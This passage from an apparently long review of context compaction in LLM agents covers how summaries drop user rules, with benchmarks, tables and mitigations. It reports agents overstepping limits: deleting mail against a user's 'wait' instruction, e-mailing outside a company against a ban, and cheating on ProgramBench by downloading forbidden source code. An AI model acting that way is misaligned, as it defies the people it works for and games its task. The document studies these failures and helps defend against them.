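Here $c_{\text{no rule}}$ is compliance with a full history that never contained the rule, and $c_{\text{rule last}}$ is compliance when the rule comes directly after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool-use histories, the three values are 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so

$$ER = \frac{60.7 - 46.1}{98.4 - 46.1} \approx 0.28$$

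Compaction accounts for only part of the missing 72%. Even with the full history, including the rule, compliance was only 65.1%, which would give 0.36 by the same formula. The model was already sometimes failing to follow a rule far back in its window, much as compliance with bans declined in Gamage's conversations without any compaction.

The loss is clearer in a test where the model could write freely and call tools. The test covered six of the constraints, and the table shows the percentage of compliant responses.

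| What the model received | Two choices | Free response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history without the rule | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Full history with the rule | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 97.0 | 99.7 |

With free responses, the full history made the model much more likely to comply, and the summary removed nearly all of that benefit. (The scores for free responses leave out those that the judge found unclear.)

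### Behind the 17% average

On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The average hides large differences between summarisers and between kinds of history, as these retention rates show:

| Summariser | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which keeps selected words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
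| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The first two methods don't write a summary, and the next four rows come from fairly small open models. GPT-5.4-mini is the only commercial model, and without it the average is 6%. It did better even though its histories were longer, at about 220,000 tokens, but it was tested on only 300 cases per kind. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on those tests and ruled out larger models because of the cost, so 17% is not an estimate for a current flagship model.

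GPT-5.4-mini's results range from 6.7% to 98.0% with the same prompt. The research histories have one user message, the tool-use histories have nine on average, and the chats have 257. In a chat stitched together from more than a hundred conversations, the rule is one of hundreds of user requests, and a summariser may treat it as part of an old topic. But the number of messages can't be the only reason for the variation, because with Anthropic's prompt the same model kept fewer rules in the research histories than in the tool-use histories, which have more user messages.

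Real coding sessions look better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that 81% of the users' constraints survived the next summary. The loss was uneven, however. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. (Coding agents often go through many summaries in one task, which gives a rule more chances to disappear.)

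Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them. Models given the summaries still chose the compliant response in 80% to 86% of cases, probably because many of the constraints described what a sensible programmer would do anyway or were already reflected in the agent's earlier work. Dropping a constraint does the most harm when nothing else would lead the agent to follow it.

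### The effect of length and position

Summaries hardly grow with the text they replace. For tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt wrote 533 tokens to summarise a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 to summarise one of 100,000. Each summary token covered about 19 tokens of history in the first case and 159 in the second, which left far less space for each detail, including any rule. Retention of rules reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. For this summariser, it was 59% at 50,000 and 36% at 100,000.

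Compacting earlier might therefore seem to be the answer, but it means compacting more often. If two summaries at 50,000 tokens each kept the rule 59% of the time, independently, both would keep it in

$$0.59^2 \approx 0.35$$

of cases, no better than one summary at 100,000. The chances may not be independent, since a rule that has reached the first summary is then part of a much shorter text. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

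A rule's position also affects whether it survives in the summary. With 100,000 tokens, the same summariser kept 36% of the rules at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. This differs from the U-shaped curve in the document tests. The researchers think later rules benefit from being close to the prompt for the summary, which comes at the end. Users tend to state their conditions when they assign the task, so those conditions usually appear near the start, where the summariser is most likely to drop them.

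Users can make a summary somewhat more likely to keep their rules. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt. Repeating a rule up to about ten times also helped, and the benefit levelled off by about thirty repetitions.

### Why a summary keeps the task and drops its limits

The prompts partly explain this loss. Anthropic's default prompt, as used in ConPACT, calls for a summary that lets the model "continue to make progress towards solving the task". It mentions the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but not constraints. OpenAI's Codex prompt calls for a handoff to another model that will resume the work, and mentions constraints in one of its four points, according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

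Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing such a summary selects the information it needs to continue, and it needs constraints only to continue correctly. In the inbox, the next page number and the list of newsletters help the agent with its next step, but the rule about waiting does not. Every page of mail also reminds the agent of the task, while obeying the rule leaves no trace in the history.

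A better prompt only partly solves the problem. The Pi prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, yet 15 of the 20 summaries in the inbox test left out the rule. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The summariser still has to find the rule in 100,000 tokens, and these models often failed to find it even with the added instruction.

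*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides further evidence that the summary matters. The study gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, a rule such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so with the full history in context. After one compaction, they took the forbidden action in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. In the 81 compacted runs that were checked, models never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 40% of the time when the summary left it out.

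Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. This table gives the percentage of violations for each pair, from 15 runs each:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's summaries led to few violations whichever model acted on them, so a developer might gain more from changing the summariser than from changing the agent. In the top row, DeepSeek's summaries led to almost three times as many violations when DeepSeek acted on them as when Claude did, which doesn't support Chen's claim that the summariser alone caused the failures.

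The 30% also depends on the length limit for the summary, which Chen deliberately made tight. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compliance fell far more for company rules than for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. Yue's instruction was vulnerable in the same way as the company rules, since deleting old mail is a normal thing for an agent to do.

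### Storing constraints separately

A scaffold can store a user's rules outside the summary, so that the agent still has them even if the summary omits them. Wang and colleagues run a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, alongside the agent to pick out lasting instructions from each new user message. The model also reads the agent's previous reply, which clarifies phrases like "do that from now on". The scaffold adds these instructions to a list and places the list after the summary at every compaction. The table shows average percentages across the summarisers in ConPACT, excluding GPT-5.4-mini.

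| History | Retention, summary alone | Retention, list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

A small model succeeds here because it only has to check one message at a time for a rule, and it never reads the tool results that make up most of an agent's history.

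The extra model adds little time. It took 0.03 seconds for a research history and at most 12.93 seconds for a chat, spread over about 257 messages. But the scaffold must run it on every user message, and the list takes up space in the window for the rest of the session. Chen's version, which copies each rule back word for word after compaction, used about 47 tokens. It eliminated violations in all seven models, and in a separate test on three of them, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. But Chen's rules were already clear, quotable sentences, so that test didn't involve recognising them.

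Recognizing which instructions to keep is the harder part. The extractor did worst on constraints about actions, the type that protects an inbox, and missed about one in six of them in chats. To keep the list uncluttered, the extractor is prompted to skip anything that applies only to the current task, and to check whether an instruction would still hold if the user turned to something unrelated. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" could fail that test because it concerned one job on one inbox. Wang and colleagues report the extractor's results on the three kinds of history in ConPACT, but not on the inbox task.

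The list also needs a way to remove rules. The paper's update procedure only adds them, so a rule about waiting would stay on the list after the user says "go ahead". The retention measure also doesn't count rules that the extractor picks up by mistake, and these could stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

Some products already store part of the instructions separately. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the project's main rules file from disk after each compaction, while it summarises the rest of the conversation. This protects rules written in the file but not those typed in the chat. OpenClaw's memory file works similarly, and after the incident Yue's agent recorded there that it must get approval before acting.

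A summary may also contain a false statement that contradicts a stored rule. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found that 0.1% of one small open model's summaries and 1.3% of another's contained a permission that nobody had given or that someone had withdrawn. Replacing those sentences with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. However, Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, adding the correct permissions only partly overrode it. In the inbox session above, a stored rule would have appeared alongside a summary that described the task as deletion.

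For an action as hard to undo as emptying an inbox, the delete tool could require the user's confirmation. If the agent forgot the rule, or ignored it as it did in 13 of the 100 sessions, it still could not delete anything without approval. But the user would have to approve each batch, and the developer would have to know in advance which actions need confirmation.

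## Coding agents whose history is summarised many times

The inbox experiment involved one compaction, but an agent that programs for hours may go through dozens. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, only 9.7% of sessions had any compaction. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1% had at least 33. Compacted sessions still used 44.2% of all tokens in a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions cited by Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Token Savings*.

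After a compaction, OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Salle and colleagues tested this with frontier models on tasks lasting hours. Scores mostly held up, but the agents' summaries lost many of the task's rules.

### The compaction cycle

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes the cycle as a formula. Let $z_t$ be the history the model works from at step $t$, $a_t$ its action, $o_t$ the result and $B$ the size at which compaction starts. The scaffold first adds the new step to the history, $\bar{z}_{t+1} = z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$, and then checks the length:

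$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar{z}_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| \le B \\ C(\bar{z}_{t+1}) & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| > B \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the compaction method. Its output replaces the history for every later step, including the next compaction.

Suppose the task prompt forbids using the internet and $B$ is 160,000 tokens. The agent reads files and runs tests until its history reaches that size, writes a summary of perhaps 2,000 tokens, and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out a function's name, the agent can find it by reopening the file. But the second summary can't restore the internet ban if the first left it out, because the agent no longer has the task prompt and nothing else mentions the ban.

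### Five strategies on three long tasks

Salle and colleagues ran all their experiments in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, so that only the model and the compaction method changed. They used three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent has up to ten hours to write code that reproduces a machine-learning paper, without looking at the original authors' code. In ProgramBench, it has six hours to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model by training it further.

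The table describes the five strategies and how each affected PaperBench scores (from 0 to 1) when compaction started at 160,000 tokens.

| Strategy | What the scaffold does | PaperBench result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | Has the working model summarise its history, then starts again from the summary | 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Placeholders | Replaces old tool results with a short note, keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent ones, and summarises when that isn't enough | Close to self-summary for all models |
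| Saved copy | Writes the full history to a file before summarising and tells the agent where it is | About 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex, little change for the others |
| Less reasoning | Removes reasoning older than ten turns before summarising | 0.43 for GPT-5.4, no drop for the others |
| Smaller summariser | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | 0.43 for GPT-5.4, 0.18 for GPT-5.3-Codex, no clear change for Claude Opus 4.6 |

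No strategy clearly beat self-summary on any of the three benchmarks. Some strategies that discarded more information did much worse, but only with certain models. Haiku's summaries worked for Opus, perhaps because Anthropic makes both. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with a saved copy, which is harder to explain and may be chance, since the agent still gets the usual summary and doesn't have to open the file.

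The samples are small enough for chance to affect the results. The study used three papers, two programs and six combinations of base model and target test, with two runs per task and setting. Each PaperBench score in the table is therefore based on about six runs.

### When compaction starts

The researchers also varied the trigger, the history size at which self-summary began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

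| Model | Context window | Compactions per run, trigger at 160,000 | Trigger at 380,000 | Effect of the earlier trigger on PaperBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.7 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,050,000 | 15.1 | 2.0 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 | From about 0.60 to 0.38 |

Codex scored about 0.60 with compaction triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. On ProgramBench, its scores hardly changed, perhaps because nearly everything the agent needs there is in its files. PostTrainBench scores varied too much from run to run to show an effect for any model. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged at most one compaction per run, so its results are weak evidence about compaction's effects.

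The best evidence that a model can work through repeated compaction comes from GPT-5.4, which did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions than in runs with few. Codex's scores began to fall at about eight compactions, and with 16 or more they were roughly 0.10 below its average for the same tasks. Newer models may write better summaries or may have had more training on continuing from a summary, but the study can't separate these explanations.

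A run can also compact many times because it is already stuck. The Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time repeating the same tests and rereading files, so they kept going and compacting after they got stuck. The comparison of triggers avoids this problem because the researchers chose the trigger, but its results are noisy, with about six runs per point.

Salle and colleagues tested triggers only up to 38% of a million-token window, because their runs would rarely have reached later ones. The flat scores therefore don't show how Opus or GPT-5.4 would do if the agent filled most of its window before summarising, as most scaffolds do. At the other extreme, *You don't need long context* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol only 12,000 tokens in total on conversations with many tool calls, and the model did slightly better than without compaction.

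### Three rules against cheating

Under the ProgramBench prompt, the agent must not copy the original program's source or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation instead of wrapping the original. These rules appear only in the first message, and in this scaffold the summary replaces that message too.

Claude Sonnet 5 checked whether each summary still contained each rule, even if reworded. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, Sonnet had usually counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the summaries may have lost slightly more rules than Sonnet's counts show.

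On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. OpenCode's summary prompt explicitly asks for constraints that should persist, so the model dropped them despite an instruction to keep them. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Rules missing from the average summary |
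|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Opus compacts least often, so the later summaries come mostly from the two GPT models, which lose more rules from the start. Part of the rise in the average from 0.92 to 1.93 is therefore probably due to the changing mix of models, rather than to rules disappearing within a run.

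The loss is also slower than simple compounding would predict. The first summary kept 2.08 of the 3 rules, or 69%. If every later summary also kept each remaining rule 69% of the time, independently, the number left after ten would be

$$3 \times 0.69^{10} \approx 0.07$$

In fact, 1.07 were left. A rule that gets into the first summary evidently has a good chance of staying in later ones, perhaps because the next summariser receives it in a short list near the start instead of in a long task prompt, so the first compaction matters most, at least for rules given at the beginning.

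### What the files restore

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal is fixed, nobody interrupts with new instructions, and the agent's work is on disk. After a compaction, the agent can read its code, run the tests and work out what remains to be done. But rules such as the ban on using the internet aren't recorded on disk, so the agent can lose them and still get the same score.

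Real users often add instructions as the work goes on. The 44 user sessions mentioned in the previous section come from a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The collection holds almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns.

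The 44 sessions contained 269 constraints that still applied when compaction began. The next summary lost limits on scope, such as "don't touch this file", about six times as often as feature requests. It also dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but found the same gap between feature requests and the other two types.

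Losing a feature request does little harm because the agent can still see the half-built feature in the files. This doesn't explain why feature requests survive more often in the summary itself, because the judges looked only at the summary's text. The researchers suggest that a summariser keeps mainly what it needs to continue, which would explain the result, but they didn't test this directly. One test would be to keep the rules in a project file and check whether summaries still dropped them as often, and whether the agent reread the file.

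### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Some ProgramBench agents cheated, for example by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues write that the cheating began before the first compaction, so it could not have started because compaction removed the rules. Their appendix supports this for only one of the three models. The table shows when each cheating run first broke a rule.

| Model | Cheating runs | Before any compaction | Later, rule still in the latest summary | Later, rule missing from it | Unclear |
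|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Opus usually broke a rule within about 30 steps of the start, in runs of about 1,400 steps, while the full prompt was still in its context window, so the loss of the rules can't have caused those violations. The GPT models mostly broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but this doesn't show that the omission was the cause, because their summaries lacked most of the rules nearly all the time. The average Codex summary was missing 91% of the rules, so by chance alone about eight of Codex's nine later violations would have come after a summary without the relevant rule, compared with the six that did.

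A more careful test used the 60 runs that had not cheated before their first compaction. For each summary and each rule, the researchers checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%). With only 26 violations, all of the internet ban, a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

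In the user sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). This difference could also be due to chance. Agents violated none of the six dropped limits on scope that became relevant again.

The inbox experiment gives much stronger evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour, since restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. This may be because an agent asked to clean up an inbox has an obvious reason to delete messages once the rule is gone, while an agent that has spent hours writing its own code has less reason to fetch someone else's program.

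### Placeholders for old tool results

Placeholders had already done well on shorter tasks. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared them with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Tool results made up about 84% of the text in an average turn, so they were the obvious thing to cut. The placeholder method kept the tool results from the last ten turns and replaced older ones with a note such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", but left the agent's reasoning and actions intact. The summary method condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten unchanged.

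The table gives the percentage of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
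| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Agents solved about as many issues with placeholders as with summaries, and placeholders cost less in four of the five set-ups. Both methods cost roughly half as much as keeping the full history, except when Qwen3-32B reasoned first. But Gemini with reasoning solved fewer issues under either method than it did with its full history.

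Writing the summaries accounted for at most 7.2% of the cost. Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with placeholders, perhaps because summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop.

The placeholder method needs some tuning. In OpenHands, a different scaffold, a window of ten turns lowered the score sharply, and placeholders matched summaries only with a window of 58. The history also keeps growing, because placeholders don't replace the agent's reasoning. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore tested a combination that uses placeholders first and adds a summary only when the run becomes long. On 50 issues, the combination cost 7% less than placeholders alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

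### The same comparison in 2026

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with four newer open models and context limits of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Average success rates were again similar across methods, and the combination was the cheapest in seven of eight pairings of model and benchmark. Placeholders alone were no longer cheaper than summaries when the context limit was low. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 51.4% of SWE-bench issues at $2.57 each with placeholders and 58.4% at $1.25 each with summaries. Histories with placeholders still filled almost the whole limit, so each call cost more.

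The same study stored the original tool results and gave the agent a tool to reopen them. In more than half of the settings, no agent used it. Having the tool made no consistent difference to the scores, and the saved copies in Salle and colleagues' study didn't help either. Newer models may use such a tool more. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, chose when to compact. They later retrieved something from 3.5% to 18.6% of their compactions, depending on the model.

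Satish and colleagues found larger differences between methods in almost 35,000 runs with three small open models. These are the percentages of issues solved on 100 SWE-bench tasks, with three attempts each:

| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summary of everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.0 | 53.7 | 42.0 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 55.7 | 53.0 | 52.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.0 | 38.7 | 28.3 |

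The summaries here replaced even the most recent steps. All three models scored 7 to 9 points higher when a structured summary covered only the older part of the history.

Similar totals can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. With placeholders followed by a summary, Qwen solved 52 tasks instead of 53, but it gained seven and lost eight. (Some of that turnover would occur if the same set-up ran twice.)

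On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, 11 of 12 compaction methods lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent fixing a bug can work out where it was by reading the code, while command-line work depends more on results that appeared on the screen only once. If they are right, scores in the other studies held steady partly because of the kind of task. The test can't confirm this explanation because Qwen's history also grew faster on Terminal-Bench and the scaffold compacted it more often.

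### Avoiding a summary of a summary

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, tried to stop losses from accumulating. In the usual method, each new summary covers the previous summary $C_{t-1}$ and the work since then, $L_t$. Theirs covers only the recent work:

$$\text{usual: } C_t = f(C_{t-1} \oplus L_t) \qquad \text{CliffCompaction: } C_t = f(L_t)$$

The function $f$ shortens the history by deleting text, without rewriting any of it. It cuts the agent's reasoning to 300 characters per turn, reduces each tool call to its name and main arguments, and drops tool results of more than 500 characters. It keeps the task prompt and the latest turns in full. At each compaction, the scaffold throws away the previous condensed block.

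On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 completed 61.4% of tasks with this method and 55.5% with the scaffold's own summaries. With its full history, it completed 59.2%. The method avoids both rewriting text and reusing old summaries, so the comparison doesn't show that summarising summaries caused the lower score.

The design suits tasks whose instructions all come at the start. Text from the middle of a session disappears after at most two compactions, so a user's later instruction to "leave the database alone" would be lost unless the agent had since repeated it.

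Several of these scaffolds never compact the first message, which avoids the loss that Salle and colleagues measured on ProgramBench. The three anti-cheating rules would have stayed in the window throughout, but instructions a user adds later could still be lost. Mistral Vibe, one of eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, goes further and puts earlier user messages back into the context after each compaction. In most coding sessions those messages are a small share of the text, so keeping them word for word takes up little space, though the agent then also sees instructions that the user has since withdrawn.

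## Memory kept outside the context window

A scaffold that restores the user's messages after each compaction relies on a copy kept outside the context window. Other designs store much more outside the window, such as notes, tool results or the whole input, and the agent fetches what it needs. External memory prevents an omission only if the agent fetches the right text and uses it.

### The window as fast memory

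Keeping memory outside the context window goes back to *MemGPT* (2023), which borrowed the idea from operating systems. In a process called paging, an operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk, so a program can work as if the fast memory were much bigger. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it keeps a searchable record of all past messages and an archive for documents and long-term knowledge outside that window. The model moves text in and out by calling functions, and it can make several calls before replying to the user.

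When a program asks for data that isn't in fast memory, the computer detects this and fetches the data, but a language model gets no such signal when it lacks a fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls it "memory blindness" when an agent doesn't know that a critical fact is in its archive.

MemGPT's developers tested it on long documents and long conversations, and it later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Current agents use several variations on the idea.

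The simplest form of external memory is a file where the agent saves notes, though it may not open the file again when it needs them. Some scaffolds put saved information in the context automatically. *StateAct* (2026), a system for operating a computer, shows the model a task checklist at every turn. *AgentEvolver* (2026) always includes a short index of the plan, with links to detailed records that the agent can open.

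A searchable store holds more text than the agent could reread. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits the text into chunks and returns the chunks that best match a query. Systems such as Mem0, A-Mem and MemoryOS add their own methods of extracting and organising what they store.

Sub-agents do part of the work in their own context windows. In StateAct, the main agent delegates an average of 4.2 subtasks per task. Each sub-agent works for up to 50 turns and returns a short report, so its screenshots and failed attempts never enter the main agent's window.

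Folding has a similar effect within one agent. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent branches off to do a subtask, then replaces the steps with a summary of the outcome. On research and software tasks, the trained agent did at least as well as ordinary agents while keeping a tenth as much text in its window. Training is difficult because each summary changes the agent's later input, so *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses separate training signals for the model's summaries and its other actions.

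### Where a date can go missing

Suppose the landlord's letter in the inbox example says that the signed lease must arrive by 14 March. The inbox agent reads it on Monday and plans the user's week on Friday, after the letter has left its window. The date has to survive four stages:

| Stage | What should happen | What the agent or the store may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent notes the date and what it is for | The note says "landlord wrote about the lease", without the date |
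| Storing | The software files the note so that a search can find it | The date and the word "lease" end up in different chunks |
| Searching | The agent looks for deadlines before it plans the week | It never searches, or the note ranks sixth and the tool returns five |
| Reading | The note enters the window, and the agent adds the date to the plan | The agent overlooks it among the other results |

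If each of the four stages independently worked 95% of the time, the date would reach the plan in $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ of cases. If a later letter moves the deadline, the store may still return the old date. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that a stored item keep its source and degree of certainty. Otherwise, a summary can change "not checked" to "verified".

The user sees the same missing deadline whichever stage failed, so a developer needs a log of the memory operations to find the cause. Checking the final result directly can at least reveal the omission. In one StateAct run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file was complete, but a separate check of the calendar found only eight.

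### The input as a variable

A note-taking agent has to choose what to write down before it is clear what it will need later. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) avoid this choice in *Recursive Language Models* by keeping the entire input outside the context window and letting the model inspect it with code.

The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model first receives only the question and some facts about the variable, such as its length. It then writes code that prints a passage, searches for a word or cuts the text into pieces. The scaffold runs the code and returns the printed output, up to a limit that keeps it from filling the window. A later version of the set-up, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), allows 20,000 characters of output per block of code. The code can also call a language model on any piece of text and save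 the reply in another variable, so the model can write a loop that processes a thousand pieces, each in a fresh window. When it has finished, it can name a variable as its answer, which allows the answer to be longer than the model's output limit.

For one question, GPT-5 had to find who had won a beauty pageant at a festival named after a fish stew. The input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5's window holds. GPT-5 searched for words from the question, such as "festival", and for terms it guessed might be relevant, such as the names of Filipino dishes. It found a promising article and sent it to a sub-call, which returned a name. GPT-5 checked the name with two more calls and gave the correct answer, at a total cost of $0.079.

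### The same model with different scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues compared this system with other ways of giving GPT-5 a long input. GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. BrowseComp-Plus consists of search questions like the one about the pageant, and the task in OOLONG-Pairs is to list all pairs of users who meet some condition. The table gives the score and, where known, the average cost per question.

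| Scaffold | Questions about code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| None | 24.0, $0.13 | 0.0 | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Summaries when the window is full | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
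| Recursive system, no sub-calls | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Recursive system, one level of sub-calls | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
| Recursive system, three levels | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

The summarising agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. A BrowseComp-Plus answer depends on a few documents, and a summariser that knows the question can keep the relevant parts. OOLONG-Pairs depends on nearly every entry. But lost details can't be the main reason for the 0.1, because plain GPT-5 scored the same with the whole text in its window. At 32,000 tokens, the text was probably too short to trigger a summary at all. (The 70.5 may also understate what summaries can do. To save money, the researchers had the much weaker GPT-5-nano write them.)

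Part of the difficulty of OOLONG-Pairs is writing out the answer. In one question, 131 users met the condition, which makes $131 \times 130 / 2 = 8{,}515$ pairs. A short program can generate that list, but a model needs tens of thousands of tokens to write it out. Generating the list with code may be why the recursive system scored 43.9 even without sub-calls. OpenCode can also run code, but its model has to write the final reply itself.

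Without sub-calls, the system did worse on OOLONG than plain GPT-5, because it had to sort the questions into categories by keyword. With one level of sub-calls, it gained 20 points.

On search questions, the recursive system did no better than OpenCode, a coding agent that had the input in a file. OpenCode scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, the highest in the comparison. When it received the text in its prompt instead, it scored 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 18.0 on the code questions. Moving the text out of the window evidently accounted for most of the improvement on those two tests, and recursion helped on the tests that need nearly every line. The samples are small, with 50 questions for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs, so the OOLONG differences between two and three levels of recursion are weak evidence that either depth is better.

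Stored variables can also hold intermediate results. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with the recursive system, although its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The researchers then told the model in the recursive system to split each problem into parts, delegate them and store every checked answer in a dictionary, which raised the overall score to 65.6%. Similar instructions lowered the score of GPT-5.2 alone to 28.6%, so they helped only when the model could delegate the parts and store the answers.

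### Failed runs and runaway costs

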